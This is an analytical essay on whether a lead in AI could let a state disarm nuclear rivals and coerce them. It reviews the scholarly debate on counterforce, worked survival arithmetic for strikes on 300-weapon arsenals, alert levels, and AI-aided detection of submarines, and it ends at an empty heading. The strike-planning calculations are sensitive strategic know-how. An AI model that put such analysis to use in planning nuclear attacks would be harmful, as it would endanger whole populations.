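# Would the First State with AI-Enabled Counterforce Gain Coercive Power over Nuclear Rivals?

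## The claim and what would have to be true

Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation. A government considering an attack on a nuclear-armed state has to expect that some of that state's weapons will survive and be used against its own cities. Strategists call the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still respond with unacceptable damage a second-strike capability. When two rivals both have it, their situation is called mutual assured destruction. Military planners have nevertheless worked throughout the nuclear age on counterforce, which means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that command them rather than its cities. Their main obstacle has been that no attacker could be certain of finding every weapon (Loss 2019, *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*). Several analysts now think that a large lead in artificial intelligence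 could remove that obstacle.

In the strongest form of the claim, one state gets far enough ahead in AI to quickly and cheaply design and build the sensors, missiles and interceptors it needs to destroy a rival's nuclear forces and shoot down any surviving missiles the rival launches. The rival has no comparable AI and cannot restore its deterrent in time. The leader can then coerce the rival with little need to attack, because both governments know the leader would win a war. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that AI could cut the cost of military hardware enough to make this realistic by the mid-2030s, and that the leading state would have "enormous leverage" even if it never used a nuclear weapon. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the end state a "strategic monopoly" on power. It distinguishes this from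 "subnuclear dominance", in which AI gives a state, for example, a cyberweapon that can wreck a rival's infrastructure but leaves its nuclear deterrent intact.

The worry is older than today's AI. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* recounts that Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two leading scholars of nuclear strategy, warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending. That was twenty years ago, which is a reason for some caution now that the same claim is being made about AI.

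### Why surviving weapons put a ceiling on demands

The United States and Russia show how the limit works. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace offhandedly put the American economy at "like 15 times" Russia's, a ratio that fits market exchange rates much better than purchasing power. American conventional forces are also far stronger. Despite these advantages, Washington doesn't get its way on matters the Kremlin cares about enough, because Russian leaders can always respond with moves that raise the risk of nuclear escalation or a nuclear accident, and a bigger economy doesn't reduce that risk for people in American cities.

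Winter-Levy traces the reasoning to Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, two of the main theorists of nuclear strategy, who argued that disputes between nuclear-armed states depend less on strength than on resolve, meaning how much risk of nuclear war each side will accept over the issue. This still leaves a lot of room for pressure, and nuclear-armed states sanction one another, race one another and could still end up at war. The limit on coercion applies to demands that concern a state's territory or the survival of its regime. North Korea is the extreme case. By Winter-Levy's figure, the United States and South Korea together have roughly a thousandfold economic advantage over it, yet they have had little success in making it do things it seriously objects to.

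Even an enormous lead in AI might not let a state coerce its nuclear rivals. In a March 2025 Lawfare article, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib find it easy to imagine that the first country with artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) would win a conventional war, perhaps against every other country at once. They then turn to the second strike, which, according to deterrence theory, holds off even an opponent with overwhelming conventional superiority. The argument about coercion therefore depends heavily on whether AI can take away a rival's second strike.

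### Terms

Coercion means using threats to change what another state does. Deterrence uses threats to keep a state from acting, while compellence uses them to make it act or stop something it is already doing. A US warning to China not to invade Taiwan is deterrence. A US demand that China accept Taiwan's independence, an example from the forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, is compellence. People who say that a state that leads in AI could dictate terms are mostly talking about compellence. A capability that only made US warnings over Taiwan somewhat more believable would matter, but it would fall well short of what they claim.

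A disarming strike, or "splendid first strike", is a first strike meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate. This standard is hard to meet because, as Loss notes, even one working warhead could do unacceptable damage in return. Damage limitation is a less demanding goal, in which the attacker accepts that some retaliation will come and tries to reduce the harm.

Analysts disagree about how much that lesser goal is worth. The view that Winter-Levy describes as dominant among academics is that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would gain the United States very little, since the other 10% would still devastate it. The opposing view, which has long shaped US government policy, is that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that a state able to limit its losses to two can make more credible threats. Better sensors will not settle the disagreement, because what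 counts as unacceptable damage depends on the leader and the stakes, and nobody can determine it in advance. The disagreement matters here because, on the damage-limitation view, the state ahead in AI could gain some leverage long before it could disarm anyone completely.

A state has nuclear primacy if it could carry out a disarming strike on its rivals and they could not do the same to it. Writers on AI often prefer the term "decisive strategic advantage", which Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines as the ability to disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. Disabling every arsenal at once is much harder than overpowering a single rival, and the two are easy to confuse. A state that could disarm North Korea might be unable to disarm Russia.

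Strategic stability consists of crisis stability, in which neither side has a strong reason to strike first in a confrontation, and arms-race stability, in which neither has a strong reason to build up its forces in peacetime. Crisis stability depends partly on fear and misperception, but also on the forces themselves. Loss isolates the effect of the forces with a method from two RAND analysts, Glenn Kent and David Thaler, which compares how badly each side would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it struck second. If a state expects to lose most of its weapons by waiting, waiting looks dangerous even to a cautious leader. In peacetime, the same expectation gives the state a reason to build more weapons. This buildup can begin before any state has lost its deterrent. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, describes the United States, China and Russia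 as already upgrading their arsenals to close perceived deterrence gaps.

### Five links

For an AI lead to become coercive power over a nuclear rival, five things have to hold:

1. The leader can disarm the rival, or come close enough that it could bear the retaliation that remains.
2. The rival cannot restore its forces in time by hiding them better, adding to them or finding other ways to deliver a weapon.
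3. Both sides believe this. The leader's government trusts the capability enough to stake its own cities on it, and the rival's government accepts that its forces are exposed.
4. The threat to strike is credible, and complying leaves the rival better off than refusing.
5. The rival does not act first, whether against the leader's AI programme or with its own nuclear weapons, while it still can.

Some of these conditions include several others. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who gave the 80,000 Hours interview with Winter-Levy, says there are broadly three ways to take away a second strike: destroy the whole arsenal, disable the command networks that would order retaliation, or build missile defences good enough to stop it. Pimpale divides the task into six parts and says the attacker must manage them all simultaneously. The attacker has to get round launch on warning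 (the practice of firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before they land), destroy the submarines, the mobile launchers and the silos, intercept what is left, and overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons at all. Requiring all six slightly overstates the difficulty, since by his own account better interception makes up for a less thorough strike.

Convincing a leader that the capability would work is also harder than it may look from outside. Lalwani asks her listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. He would have to act on a capability that no one had ever tested as a whole, because nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on the real target.

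Suppose, generously, that each of the five links is 80% likely. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The whole story can therefore be unlikely even if every step in it is convincing. The 80% is only an illustration, and no one has good evidence for the probability of any of the five links.

The links are not independent, though, so the chance that they all hold could be much higher or lower. With five links at 80% each, it could be as high as 80% if the links all hold or fail together, or as low as zero if at least one always fails.

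The case for a higher number is that much of the chain depends on the size and speed of the lead, so multiplying five separate guesses would understate the odds. In Pimpale's cost argument, one fall in the price of military engineering eases several of the attacker's problems together, while the rival still pays the old price for every countermeasure. Winter-Levy also thinks the critical comparison is between how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts. If the leader moves fast enough to disarm its rival, the rival is also less likely to have recovered in time.

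Other links conflict with each other, and people who make the claim give these less attention. Secrecy is the clearest case. As Winter-Levy points out, other states may not notice an advance that consists of better analysis of intelligence the leader already collects, whereas they would certainly notice an ocean full of new sensors or a vast missile defence. A rival that doesn't know about the advance has no reason to adapt or attack in response, but it also has no reason to obey. To coerce anyone, the leader has to show enough of the capability to be believed, and whatever it shows helps the rival work out what to fix. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, calls the question of when to reveal such clandestine capabilities difficult and leaves it open.

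A sudden lead in AI makes a disarming strike more feasible and makes it harder for the rival to recover, but it also makes the rival less likely to wait. Pruet and colleagues describe two nations, one of them permanently behind in AI. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the weaker nation would lose by attacking and can tolerate waiting. If AI abruptly gives the leader a decisive advantage, the weaker nation has a much stronger reason to attack first, because waiting may leave it worse off than war would.

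A rival might give in even if these conditions were not all met, because it wrongly believed that the leading state could disarm it. Supporters of damage limitation similarly argue that an opponent's belief in American counterforce can strengthen American threats, whether or not that belief is correct. But the leading state would be risking its own cities on a bluff, and it would have to hope that the rival neither tested the bluff nor panicked.

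### Who holds what

Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national-security figures about AI, and none expressed confidence that they could predict how this will go, though publicly stated positions are more certain.

Pimpale takes seriously the prospect that AI will end mutual vulnerability, as do Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who want states to deter any bid for a monopoly by threatening to sabotage one another's AI projects. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a weaker claim in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He is "not totally sure" the nuclear deterrent would hold against what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. He says it may hold, but the stakes are too high to count on it. He is more confident that only states with comparably powerful AI will be able to take countermeasures against AI-enabled weapons.

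Lalwani and Winter-Levy, by contrast, expect deterrence to survive, mainly because the attacker needs near-certainty against every part of an arsenal, while the defender has many cheap ways to undermine that certainty. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point predicts that AI will speed up and distort the contest between hiding and finding without ending it, and that any decisive lead may be brief and hard to recognise at the time. Edward Geist of RAND goes further, arguing that AI may help deception more than detection, and so help deterrence hold. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his view with that of Hendrycks and his co-authors. But Lalwani herself says that a very fast takeoff in AI capabilities "could really change the calculus".

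*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* doesn't fit either camp. It argues that even a large technological lead is unlikely to make a first strike certain enough to be worth the risk. But it also expects nuclear weapons to protect states with no AI base of their own only temporarily, because those states would decline economically until they could no longer resist. By this reasoning, China is probably safe, Russia is vulnerable, and the smaller nuclear powers are more vulnerable still. The leading state would gain a kind of coercive power, but mostly from economic growth and rather little from counterforce.

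Other analysts argue that the attempt is dangerous whether or not it succeeds. Loss thought in 2019 that AI would improve counterforce only marginally, a judgment that has aged badly because by AI he meant automated image recognition. But he also argued that a leader who believes an enemy attack is imminent may decide that a "good enough" strike is better than waiting, and that point still holds. Geist shares the concern about danger, despite his confidence in deception. An article from the World Economic Forum (2018), which quotes him, describes a state that comes to think it could lose its ability to retaliate and scrambles to level the field "by whatever means necessary". Pimpale expects rivals to expand their arsenals and rely more on launch on warning well before anyone achieves primacy, and Winter-Levy fears that they will give launch authority to more junior commanders. These analysts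 disagree about whether the capability will ever arrive, but they largely agree about the danger of pursuing it.

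## Working out how many weapons would survive

Analysts have tried hardest to quantify the first of the five links. They use nuclear exchange models, which list one side's weapons, give each a chance of surviving an attack and add up what remains. Leitenberg (2026), a largely historical study of US counterforce weapons, surveys more than 40 major such models from the US-Soviet rivalry alone. The models vary considerably in detail, but the basic calculation is short.

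### The basic calculation

Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear weapons, each a separate target, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, regardless of whether it destroys the others. On average, 15 weapons survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 300, or roughly one in five million. At 99% per weapon, an average of 3 survive, and the chance that none does is still only about 5%. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 300, the attacker needs about 99.965% per weapon, which means missing only about one target in 2,850.

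Each of those percentages depends on several steps. The attacker has to know where the weapon is, get a warhead there in time and destroy the target once it arrives. Extra warheads help with the later steps. If one warhead has an 80% chance of destroying a target, two have a 96% chance, as long as they fail independently. But a second warhead doesn't help if the launcher has already driven away from the location being targeted.

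The size of the arsenal matters too. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each weapon has about a 74% chance of destroying them all if the rival owns 30, but only about a 5% chance if it owns 300. The same technology could therefore threaten a small nuclear power long before it threatened a large one.

Missile defence can compensate for a less effective strike. If 5% of the weapons survive the strike and interceptors stop 80% of those, only 1% of the original arsenal reaches its targets. With 15 survivors, that means 3 weapons arrive, the same number as if the strike had been 99% effective and there had been no defence. This is why Pimpale thinks missile defence makes the scheme viable.

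| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average survivors out of 300 | Chance that none survives | Average that also get past an 80% defence | Chance that none gets past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 1 in 5 million | 3 | 5% |
| 99% | 3 | 5% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% | 0.06 | 94% |
| 99.965% | 0.1 | 90% | 0.02 | 98% |

Even so, a defence that stops 80% of surviving weapons is not enough for an attacker that insists on taking no hits. To have a 90% chance of taking none, the attacker would need to intercept about 99.3% of the survivors after a strike that destroyed 95% of the arsenal, or about 96.5% after one that destroyed 99%.

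### When failures come together

All of this assumes that failures are independent, but in a real strike many would not be. An average of 3 survivors is compatible with almost any chance of destroying every weapon. If failures are independent, that chance is 5%. But suppose the strike works perfectly unless a single fault, with a 1% chance of occurring, makes every weapon fail. The attacker then has a 99% chance of facing no survivors and a 1% chance of facing all 300, which still averages 3. Assuming independence can therefore make a perfect strike look too unlikely and hide the possibility of a disaster.

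Submarines show the effect on a small scale. Suppose that 72 of the rival's 300 weapons are on six submarines at sea, with 12 on each, and that the attacker has a 95% chance of finding any given boat. It finds all six only 74% of the time, and it still has to sink them. About 23% of the time it misses exactly one boat, and about 3% of the time it misses two or more. Grouping the weapons makes it easier to find them all, since the attacker would have only a 2.5% chance of finding 72 separate targets at 95% each, but each missed boat leaves 12 weapons instead of one.

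A shared error in detection is more serious, because it can affect the whole arsenal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival has defeated the attacker's entire method of finding weapons, perhaps with decoys that the software classifies as real launchers. The chance of complete success then cannot exceed 90%, however good the sensors are, and adding more of the same kind won't raise that limit. If the deception would leave half of the 300 weapons intact, and each of the others has a 99% chance of being destroyed, the average number of survivors rises from 3 to about 18, most of them from the case where the deception works. The attacker cannot measure that 10% in a test, because it can check how often its software recognises known launchers but has no sample of the decoys it has failed to notice.

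Something like this happened in 1991, when the US-led coalition hunted Iraq's mobile Scud missiles. Loss recounts that the coalition carried out roughly 1,500 air strikes against the launchers in 43 days. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 of them, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The official Gulf War Air Power Survey later could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Most of the objects they hit seem to have been decoys, or vehicles such as tanker trucks that looked the same to infrared sensors and radar. Most of the hundred or so reports probably contained this same mistake, so they were not independent evidence. Sensors have improved enormously since then, which makes the mistake less likely, but when it does occur it would still affect many reports at once.

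The "80% defence" has the same ambiguity. It could mean that each interception attempt independently succeeds four times in five, in which case at least one of 15 incoming weapons gets through about 96% of the time. It could also mean that the system stops every weapon in four wars out of five and none in the fifth, because the rival's decoys worked. An average of 3 weapons arrive either way, but a president would surely want to know which meaning the advisers intended.

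### The estimate for Russia

The best-known application of such a model to a modern arsenal is Lieber and Press (2006). *The End of MAD?* modelled an American surprise attack on Russia's long-range nuclear forces and concluded that the United States stood on the verge of nuclear primacy. The attack used 2,890 warheads against 799 targets, about 3.6 per target. The high ratio matters because an attacker must be extremely reliable against each target to destroy all of them. If, for illustration, each warhead had an independent 85% chance of destroying its target, a target would survive four warheads about once in 2,000 tries, and an attacker using four per target would have about a two-in-three chance of destroying all 799.

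Lieber and Press tested how much the outcome changed with the accuracy and reliability of US weapons, but their assumptions about Russia mattered more. They assumed that its submarines were in port, its bombers sat on a few runways, its mobile missiles were in their garrisons, and it could not launch anything before the first American warheads landed. They acknowledged that a surprise attack at peacetime alert levels had "a reasonable chance of success", while an attack on an alerted Russian arsenal would probably fail.

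Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, reports that commentators in Russia found the thesis logically flawed, its methodology questionable and its publication irresponsible. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a post on a specialist website, argued that factual errors in a shorter magazine version of the article undermined its conclusions. In *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), three scholars also challenged the article in letters to the journal that had published it, and Lieber and Press replied.

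The most damaging of the letters came from James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School. He argued that the model's assumptions determined its result, and that giving Russia the same advantages would have produced Russian primacy. He also pointed out that the modelled attack targeted Russia's weapons but not its command posts. Since the attack might last for days, the survivors might have time to organise some ragged retaliation. Even if the attack destroyed all of Russia's long-range forces, Russia would still have hundreds of tactical nuclear weapons that it could use against bases and ports in Europe and Japan.

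Lieber and Press answered that none of the three letters disputed their central finding that the United States could carry out a disarming strike. This is fair, but Wirtz had challenged the conditions under which the finding holds, and anyone deciding whether to attack would mostly need to know whether those conditions were met.

### What raising the alert does

Pimpale writes that in peacetime most of a nation's weapons are in silos, ports, airfields and garrisons, whose locations are fixed and known. Only a handful of submarines at sea are in unknown locations. When a government raises its alert level, it sends mobile launchers onto the roads and more submarines out of port, and the attacker has to find them again.

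In the example of the 300 weapons, suppose that 100 are on mobile launchers and that the attacker can destroy any weapon at a known location 99% of the time. If the launchers are in their garrisons, 3 weapons survive on average, one of them mobile. If the launchers disperse and the attacker's chance of finding and destroying each one falls to 80%, an average of 22 weapons survive, 20 of them mobile, and the chance that none survive falls to practically zero. The rival gains these survivors without building anything. Alert status also affects whether a state can fire its silo-based missiles before the attack reaches them.

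Wirtz's main objection is that the weapons are vulnerable in calm times, when no president has a good reason to attack. In a crisis a president might have a reason, but by then both sides will probably have raised their alert levels, and the opportunity will have passed. Even small and unprovocative steps, such as moving a few missiles out of garrison, could make a large difference to how many weapons survive.

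Lieber and Press replied that great powers don't usually leave their forces open to surprise attack, trusting that they will have time to react, and that Russia was especially unlikely to do so after Germany's surprise attack in June 1941. They also thought dispersal would protect Russia less and less. Its submarines rarely went on patrol, their crews were losing the skills needed to evade American trackers, and the United States was getting better at detecting both submarines and mobile launchers. They wrote that in a few years, dispersing a few of each might no longer be enough. But Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* finds that tracking technology does not yet threaten submarines, bombers or road-mobile missiles. A large lead in AI would matter most against dispersed forces, because it might make the attacker almost as likely to destroy a dispersed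 launcher as a parked one.

### Accuracy, sensing and smaller warheads

Lieber and Press followed their 2006 Russian model with a broader argument in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), that technology is eroding states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals. As Loss summarises it, a state can harden its weapons, for instance by putting them in concrete silos, or conceal them, but more accurate missiles defeat hardening and better remote sensing defeats concealment. In the arithmetic, greater accuracy raises the chance of destroying a located target, and better sensing raises the chance of locating it.

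Greater accuracy also allows warheads to be much smaller, and Lieber and Press expected that conventional weapons would eventually be able to destroy many targets that once required a very large nuclear explosion. Both changes could lower the death toll. One Cold War study, which Wirtz cites, estimated that an American attack on Soviet strategic forces with about 4,100 warheads would kill or injure between 25 and 54 million people. Pimpale thinks better guidance could reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. A lower toll removes one reason a leader might refuse to order the strike, which makes the strike easier to imagine and to threaten, though it doesn't reduce the number of weapons the victim has left to fire back.

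Lieber and Press recommended that the United States improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid cutting its arsenal. Their 2017 argument seems stronger on missile accuracy than on finding hidden weapons. An attacker can measure its missiles' accuracy on a test range, and a silo cannot move. But when it searches for hidden weapons, its opponent is trying to mislead it, so past performance is a much poorer guide.

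### The estimate for China

In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, takes the perspective of the state under attack. He used a simplified exchange model to test China's forces against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate had been, and remained, "far from assured". Since China had relied on this force anyway, he inferred that its standard for effective deterrence was very low.

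Wu's *Certainty of Uncertainty* calls the underlying idea "first strike uncertainty". China does not have to be sure that it can retaliate, as long as any attacker doubts its own ability to destroy all of China's weapons enough to be deterred. This approach was partly deliberate. A seminar abstract for the Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty* says that China relied on the taboo against nuclear use and put political control of its weapons ahead of their survivability.

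In the 2007 exchange, Tom Sauer of the University of Antwerp put the number of Chinese weapons with intercontinental range at 30. If a strike had an independent 95% chance of destroying each weapon, 1.5 would survive on average, and there would be about a 21% chance that none survived. That is a poor deterrent by Western standards, but an American president would still face an almost four-in-five chance that at least one weapon survived.

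There are two objections to Wu's inference. The United States may have had no reason to attack China in 2000 and 2010, in which case those years are weak evidence of how much uncertainty is enough to deter an attack. China has also expanded its arsenal considerably since then, which is hard to reconcile with a government content with a very low standard, although its leaders may have raised the standard as relations worsened. Lieber and Press warned that it would take "a considerable leap of faith" to assume that American counterforce could keep improving without provoking a Chinese build-up. The build-up did come, though American counterforce may not have caused it.

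The model also stops in 2010. In the abstract of a talk at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2019), Wu judged it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent back below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical capacity. That judgment assumes both sides can keep up in the competition, which people who expect a decisive AI lead deny.

### Current arsenals

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the standard open estimates. Its *World nuclear forces* (2026) counts about 12,187 nuclear weapons in nine states at the start of 2026, with 9,745 in military stockpiles and 4,012 deployed with operational forces. Just over half of the deployed warheads, about 2,100 to 2,200, were on ballistic missiles at high alert. The United States and Russia each have roughly 3,700 to 4,400 warheads in their stockpiles and more than 1,700 deployed,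 according to *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026), a press report on the same data in The News.

China's force is smaller but growing. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) expected it to double from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, and cited a US Defense Department projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. The worked example of 300 weapons is therefore close to China's force a few years ago. If the number reaches 700 and each weapon is a separate target, a 99% strike would leave 7 on average and have about a one in 1,100 chance of leaving none.

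An attacker usually has fewer targets than these totals suggest, because a missile can carry several warheads and a depot can hold dozens. Most of the world's warheads are not on missiles at any given moment. The Wire's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads mounted on missiles during peacetime* (2026) reports SIPRI's finding that China and India may now occasionally mount a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime, which implies that most of theirs remain in storage. Wirtz noted that gathering weapons in a few well-guarded depots protects them from thieves and terrorists but makes them easier to destroy in a war. The worked example treats every weapon as a separate target, so it somewhat overstates how many would survive.

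### How much damage is unacceptable

A strike that leaves three weapons has failed to disarm the rival, but it may have succeeded in limiting damage. A study that Wirtz cites estimated in the 1980s that 100 one-megaton warheads aimed at American cities to kill as many people as possible would promptly kill between 25 and 66 million. If deaths were proportional to the number of warheads, 3 would kill between about 750,000 and 2 million people, and 15 would kill between about 4 and 10 million. These figures are crude because the first few warheads would go to the largest cities, which would raise the deaths per warhead, while most warheads today are well below a megaton, which would lower them.

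On one view, even the lower figure is far more than any leader would risk. Sauer argues that one accurate and invulnerable weapon is enough for a second strike, since he can hardly imagine a cause for which the United States would accept the loss of a major city. Wirtz goes further and thinks even a remote possibility of retaliation will deter all but the most reckless. A symposium chapter, *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, places the belief that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly at the optimistic end of the debate. If this belief is right, the 99.965% standard is the relevant one and may even be too lenient.

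Lieber and Press think history contradicts this optimism. Germany gambled far more than one city in 1914 and again in 1939. Britain refused to make peace in 1940 and endured the Blitz, and Japan attacked a country with several times its economic output. Their nuclear example is the 1950s, when American plans called for an enormous nuclear attack on the whole Communist bloc if a Soviet invasion of Europe appeared imminent. American leaders kept this plan even though they were never certain that they would escape retaliation. They changed it only when they came to expect that part of the Soviet force would survive and destroy several American cities.

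The world wars are weaker evidence than they seem, because few of the governments that went to war in 1914 knew how destructive the war would be, whereas a leader considering a nuclear strike has a fair idea of what one warhead does to a city. The plans of the 1950s are more relevant, and they suggest a threshold somewhere between a possible bomb or two and the expected loss of several cities. But Washington accepted that risk to stop a conquest of Europe, and it never had to carry out the plans.

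The technical requirement depends heavily on the threshold. An attacker that wants a 90% chance of destroying all 300 weapons needs a 99.965% chance of destroying each one. If it accepts up to two survivors, it needs about 99.63%, which allows it to miss roughly ten times as often. If it has the 80% defence and accepts up to two hits, it needs about 98.2%.

Glaser and Fetter (2016) write that the question of whether to keep a damage-limitation capability against China is central to American nuclear strategy but has received little public attention. They report that Chinese experts became distrustful when the United States would not say whether it accepted mutual vulnerability. The experts thought the question was simple, and that if Washington couldn't answer it, something was seriously wrong between the two countries.

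## Judging what AI adds to finding and stopping nuclear weapons

Whatever threshold an attacker adopts, mobile weapons are the most likely to spoil its plan. AI has less to add against silos, because they are fixed and missiles are already accurate enough to threaten them. It could matter much more against submarines and mobile launchers, the networks that would order retaliation, and missiles already in flight. These targets correspond to Lalwani's three routes to removing a second strike: destroying the arsenal, disabling its command, and intercepting whatever survives.

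### Submarines

Ballistic-missile submarines, which carry long-range nuclear missiles and survive by staying hidden, are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic radiation, so navies search mostly by listening. Only low-frequency sound travels far, but the ocean distorts it and modern submarines make very little of it. Tom Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), a technical study by a Brookings Institution fellow, notes that nuclear-powered submarines are so hard to detect that they occasionally collide. A British and a French submarine did so in the Atlantic in 2009. American missile submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres.

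The main hope for AI is sensor fusion, which combines many weak readings into a stronger one. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy describes software that would merge sonar with magnetic detectors, satellite radar, intercepted signals and data from underwater drones. If three independent sensors each raise a false alarm over a given patch of sea once in 1,000 looks, all three do so together only once in a billion. But if each detects a real submarine 30% of the time, all three detect it together less than 3% of the time. Good software can do better than requiring all three to agree, but it still has to trade missed submarines against false alarms.

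False alarms matter so much because submarines are rare and noise is everywhere. Searching a large area means deciding thousands or millions of times an hour whether a signal is a submarine. At a million decisions an hour, software that mistakes noise for a submarine once in 100,000 times produces 240 false contacts a day, in a sea that may hold six submarines. Cutting the error rate tenfold would still leave 24 a day. Over time, false contacts also form plausible tracks of submarines that don't exist. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that once false alarms become dense enough, a tracking algorithm can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. Beyond that point, applying more intelligence to the same readings wouldn't help, but better sensors would, and an advanced AI might design them.

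Submarines are also harder to find because they move. A ship that sweeps an area for a stationary object will have found it by the end of the sweep, but a submarine can move into water that has already been searched. In the simplest model, the chance of finding it after a time t is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the time a complete sweep takes. Reaching a 95% chance takes about three times as long as one sweep, and 99% takes about 4.6 times as long. An attacker that wants a 95% chance of finding all six boats in the earlier example needs about 4.8 sweeps' worth of searching for each. A sensor with twice the range halves all these times, but the attacker still has to keep track of the first boats it finds while it looks for the last.

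An attack submarine also exposes itself by searching. Russia and China keep their missile submarines mostly in "bastions", protected waters near their own coasts where they can lay sensors on the seabed and operate ships and aircraft. Those defenses may detect an American attack submarine before it finds its target. Stefanick treats this as a race between two random searches. If the defender's sensors are three times as likely to find the intruder on a given day as the intruder is to find its target, the defender succeeds first 75% of the time. Better sonar and AI help both sides, but the defender can install and maintain them more easily close to home. The United States also has fewer attack submarines than it once did, with 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985.

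Submarines are becoming harder to detect by sound. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most areas. As shipping has increased, background noise in the Barents Sea, where Russia probably operates some of its missile submarines, has recently risen by about 10 decibels a decade, a tenfold rise in sound intensity. In the deep central part of the South China Sea, noise can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer, so software trained on one season's recordings might do badly in the next.

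Some of the boldest claims therefore concern traces other than sound. A submerged submarine disturbs the water behind it, and in some conditions satellite radar can detect the effect on the surface. Stefanick accepts this but finds no evidence that this detection works reliably in the open ocean against a missile submarine, which can patrol slowly at great depth. Satellites would also have to revisit the same waters frequently, day and night, without producing too many false alarms. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a sensor that meets all these requirements.

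A more optimistic 2025 article from City St George's, University of London, suggests that quantum magnetometers could in theory detect a steel hull from tens of kilometres away, and that undersea internet cables could act as microphones by registering tiny strains in their optical fibres. Long-range magnetic detection is difficult because a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance. Stefanick puts the usual detection range at about 1 kilometre and says some researchers claim 6 kilometres for quantum devices. Going from 1 kilometre to 6 requires 216 times the sensitivity, and going to 30 requires 27,000 times. A sensor that sensitive would also respond to decoys with a similar magnetic signature. The cable idea is harder to dismiss because the cables already cross the ocean basins, but a submarine that stays in its bastion doesn't have to cross a cable.

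Underwater drones could carry sensors closer to submarines. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* suggests that AI could eventually coordinate swarms of drones to find missile submarines and follow them on patrol. Stefanick thinks drones are unlikely to do this covertly and reliably in the next decade or two. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but no reliable distance, so following a submarine takes either one very agile drone or several working together. If several work together, the signals they exchange can reveal their presence. Drones also typically lack a submarine's endurance.

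The objection that underwater drones lack the endurance to trail a submarine may be weakening. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes two Chinese drone designs about 40 metres long and gives their range as 18,500 kilometres. At 5 knots, a drone would take about 83 days to cover that distance, roughly the length of an American submarine patrol. It would still have to stay quiet and keep up whenever the submarine accelerated.

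Horowitz also describes China's Transparent Ocean programme, which aims to connect seabed arrays, buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites through an AI system that Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain". The programme is still in research and prototyping, and he thinks AI is unlikely to make the oceans transparent because communicating under water is so difficult. According to Asia Times, some Chinese articles claim that such a system could reduce the survivability of enemy submarines to 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute respond that this would require many layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on the submarines' signatures. American missile submarines have no need to enter the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea, so a network there would mainly threaten American attack submarines and could do more to protect China's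 deterrent than to endanger America's.

The two detailed recent assessments both expect submarines to survive. Stefanick thinks they will probably remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and then only incrementally. But Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, in *Transparent Oceans?*, warn that the task of hiding these submarines may become "insuperable", and Asia Times reports that David Stupples of City St George's forecasts the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. The sceptics of transparency seem more convincing about known technologies, because they consider noise, false alarms and decoys as well as the sensitivity of the instruments. Their arguments are much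 weaker against a sensing method that nobody has thought of yet. Winter-Levy reasonably sets that possibility aside as very hard to reason about, but it is the one that people who expect superintelligence care about most.

China's submarines are also less certain to stay hidden than America's. Horowitz reports that the Chinese navy's internal documents describe its crewed submarines as highly vulnerable to US undersea surveillance. But Stefanick quotes a retired US naval intelligence officer who told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines weren't loud enough for the United States to be highly certain of finding them when a crisis began. Both statements could be true, because a fleet can be highly vulnerable even if an attacker can't be sure of finding every submarine.

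### Mobile launchers

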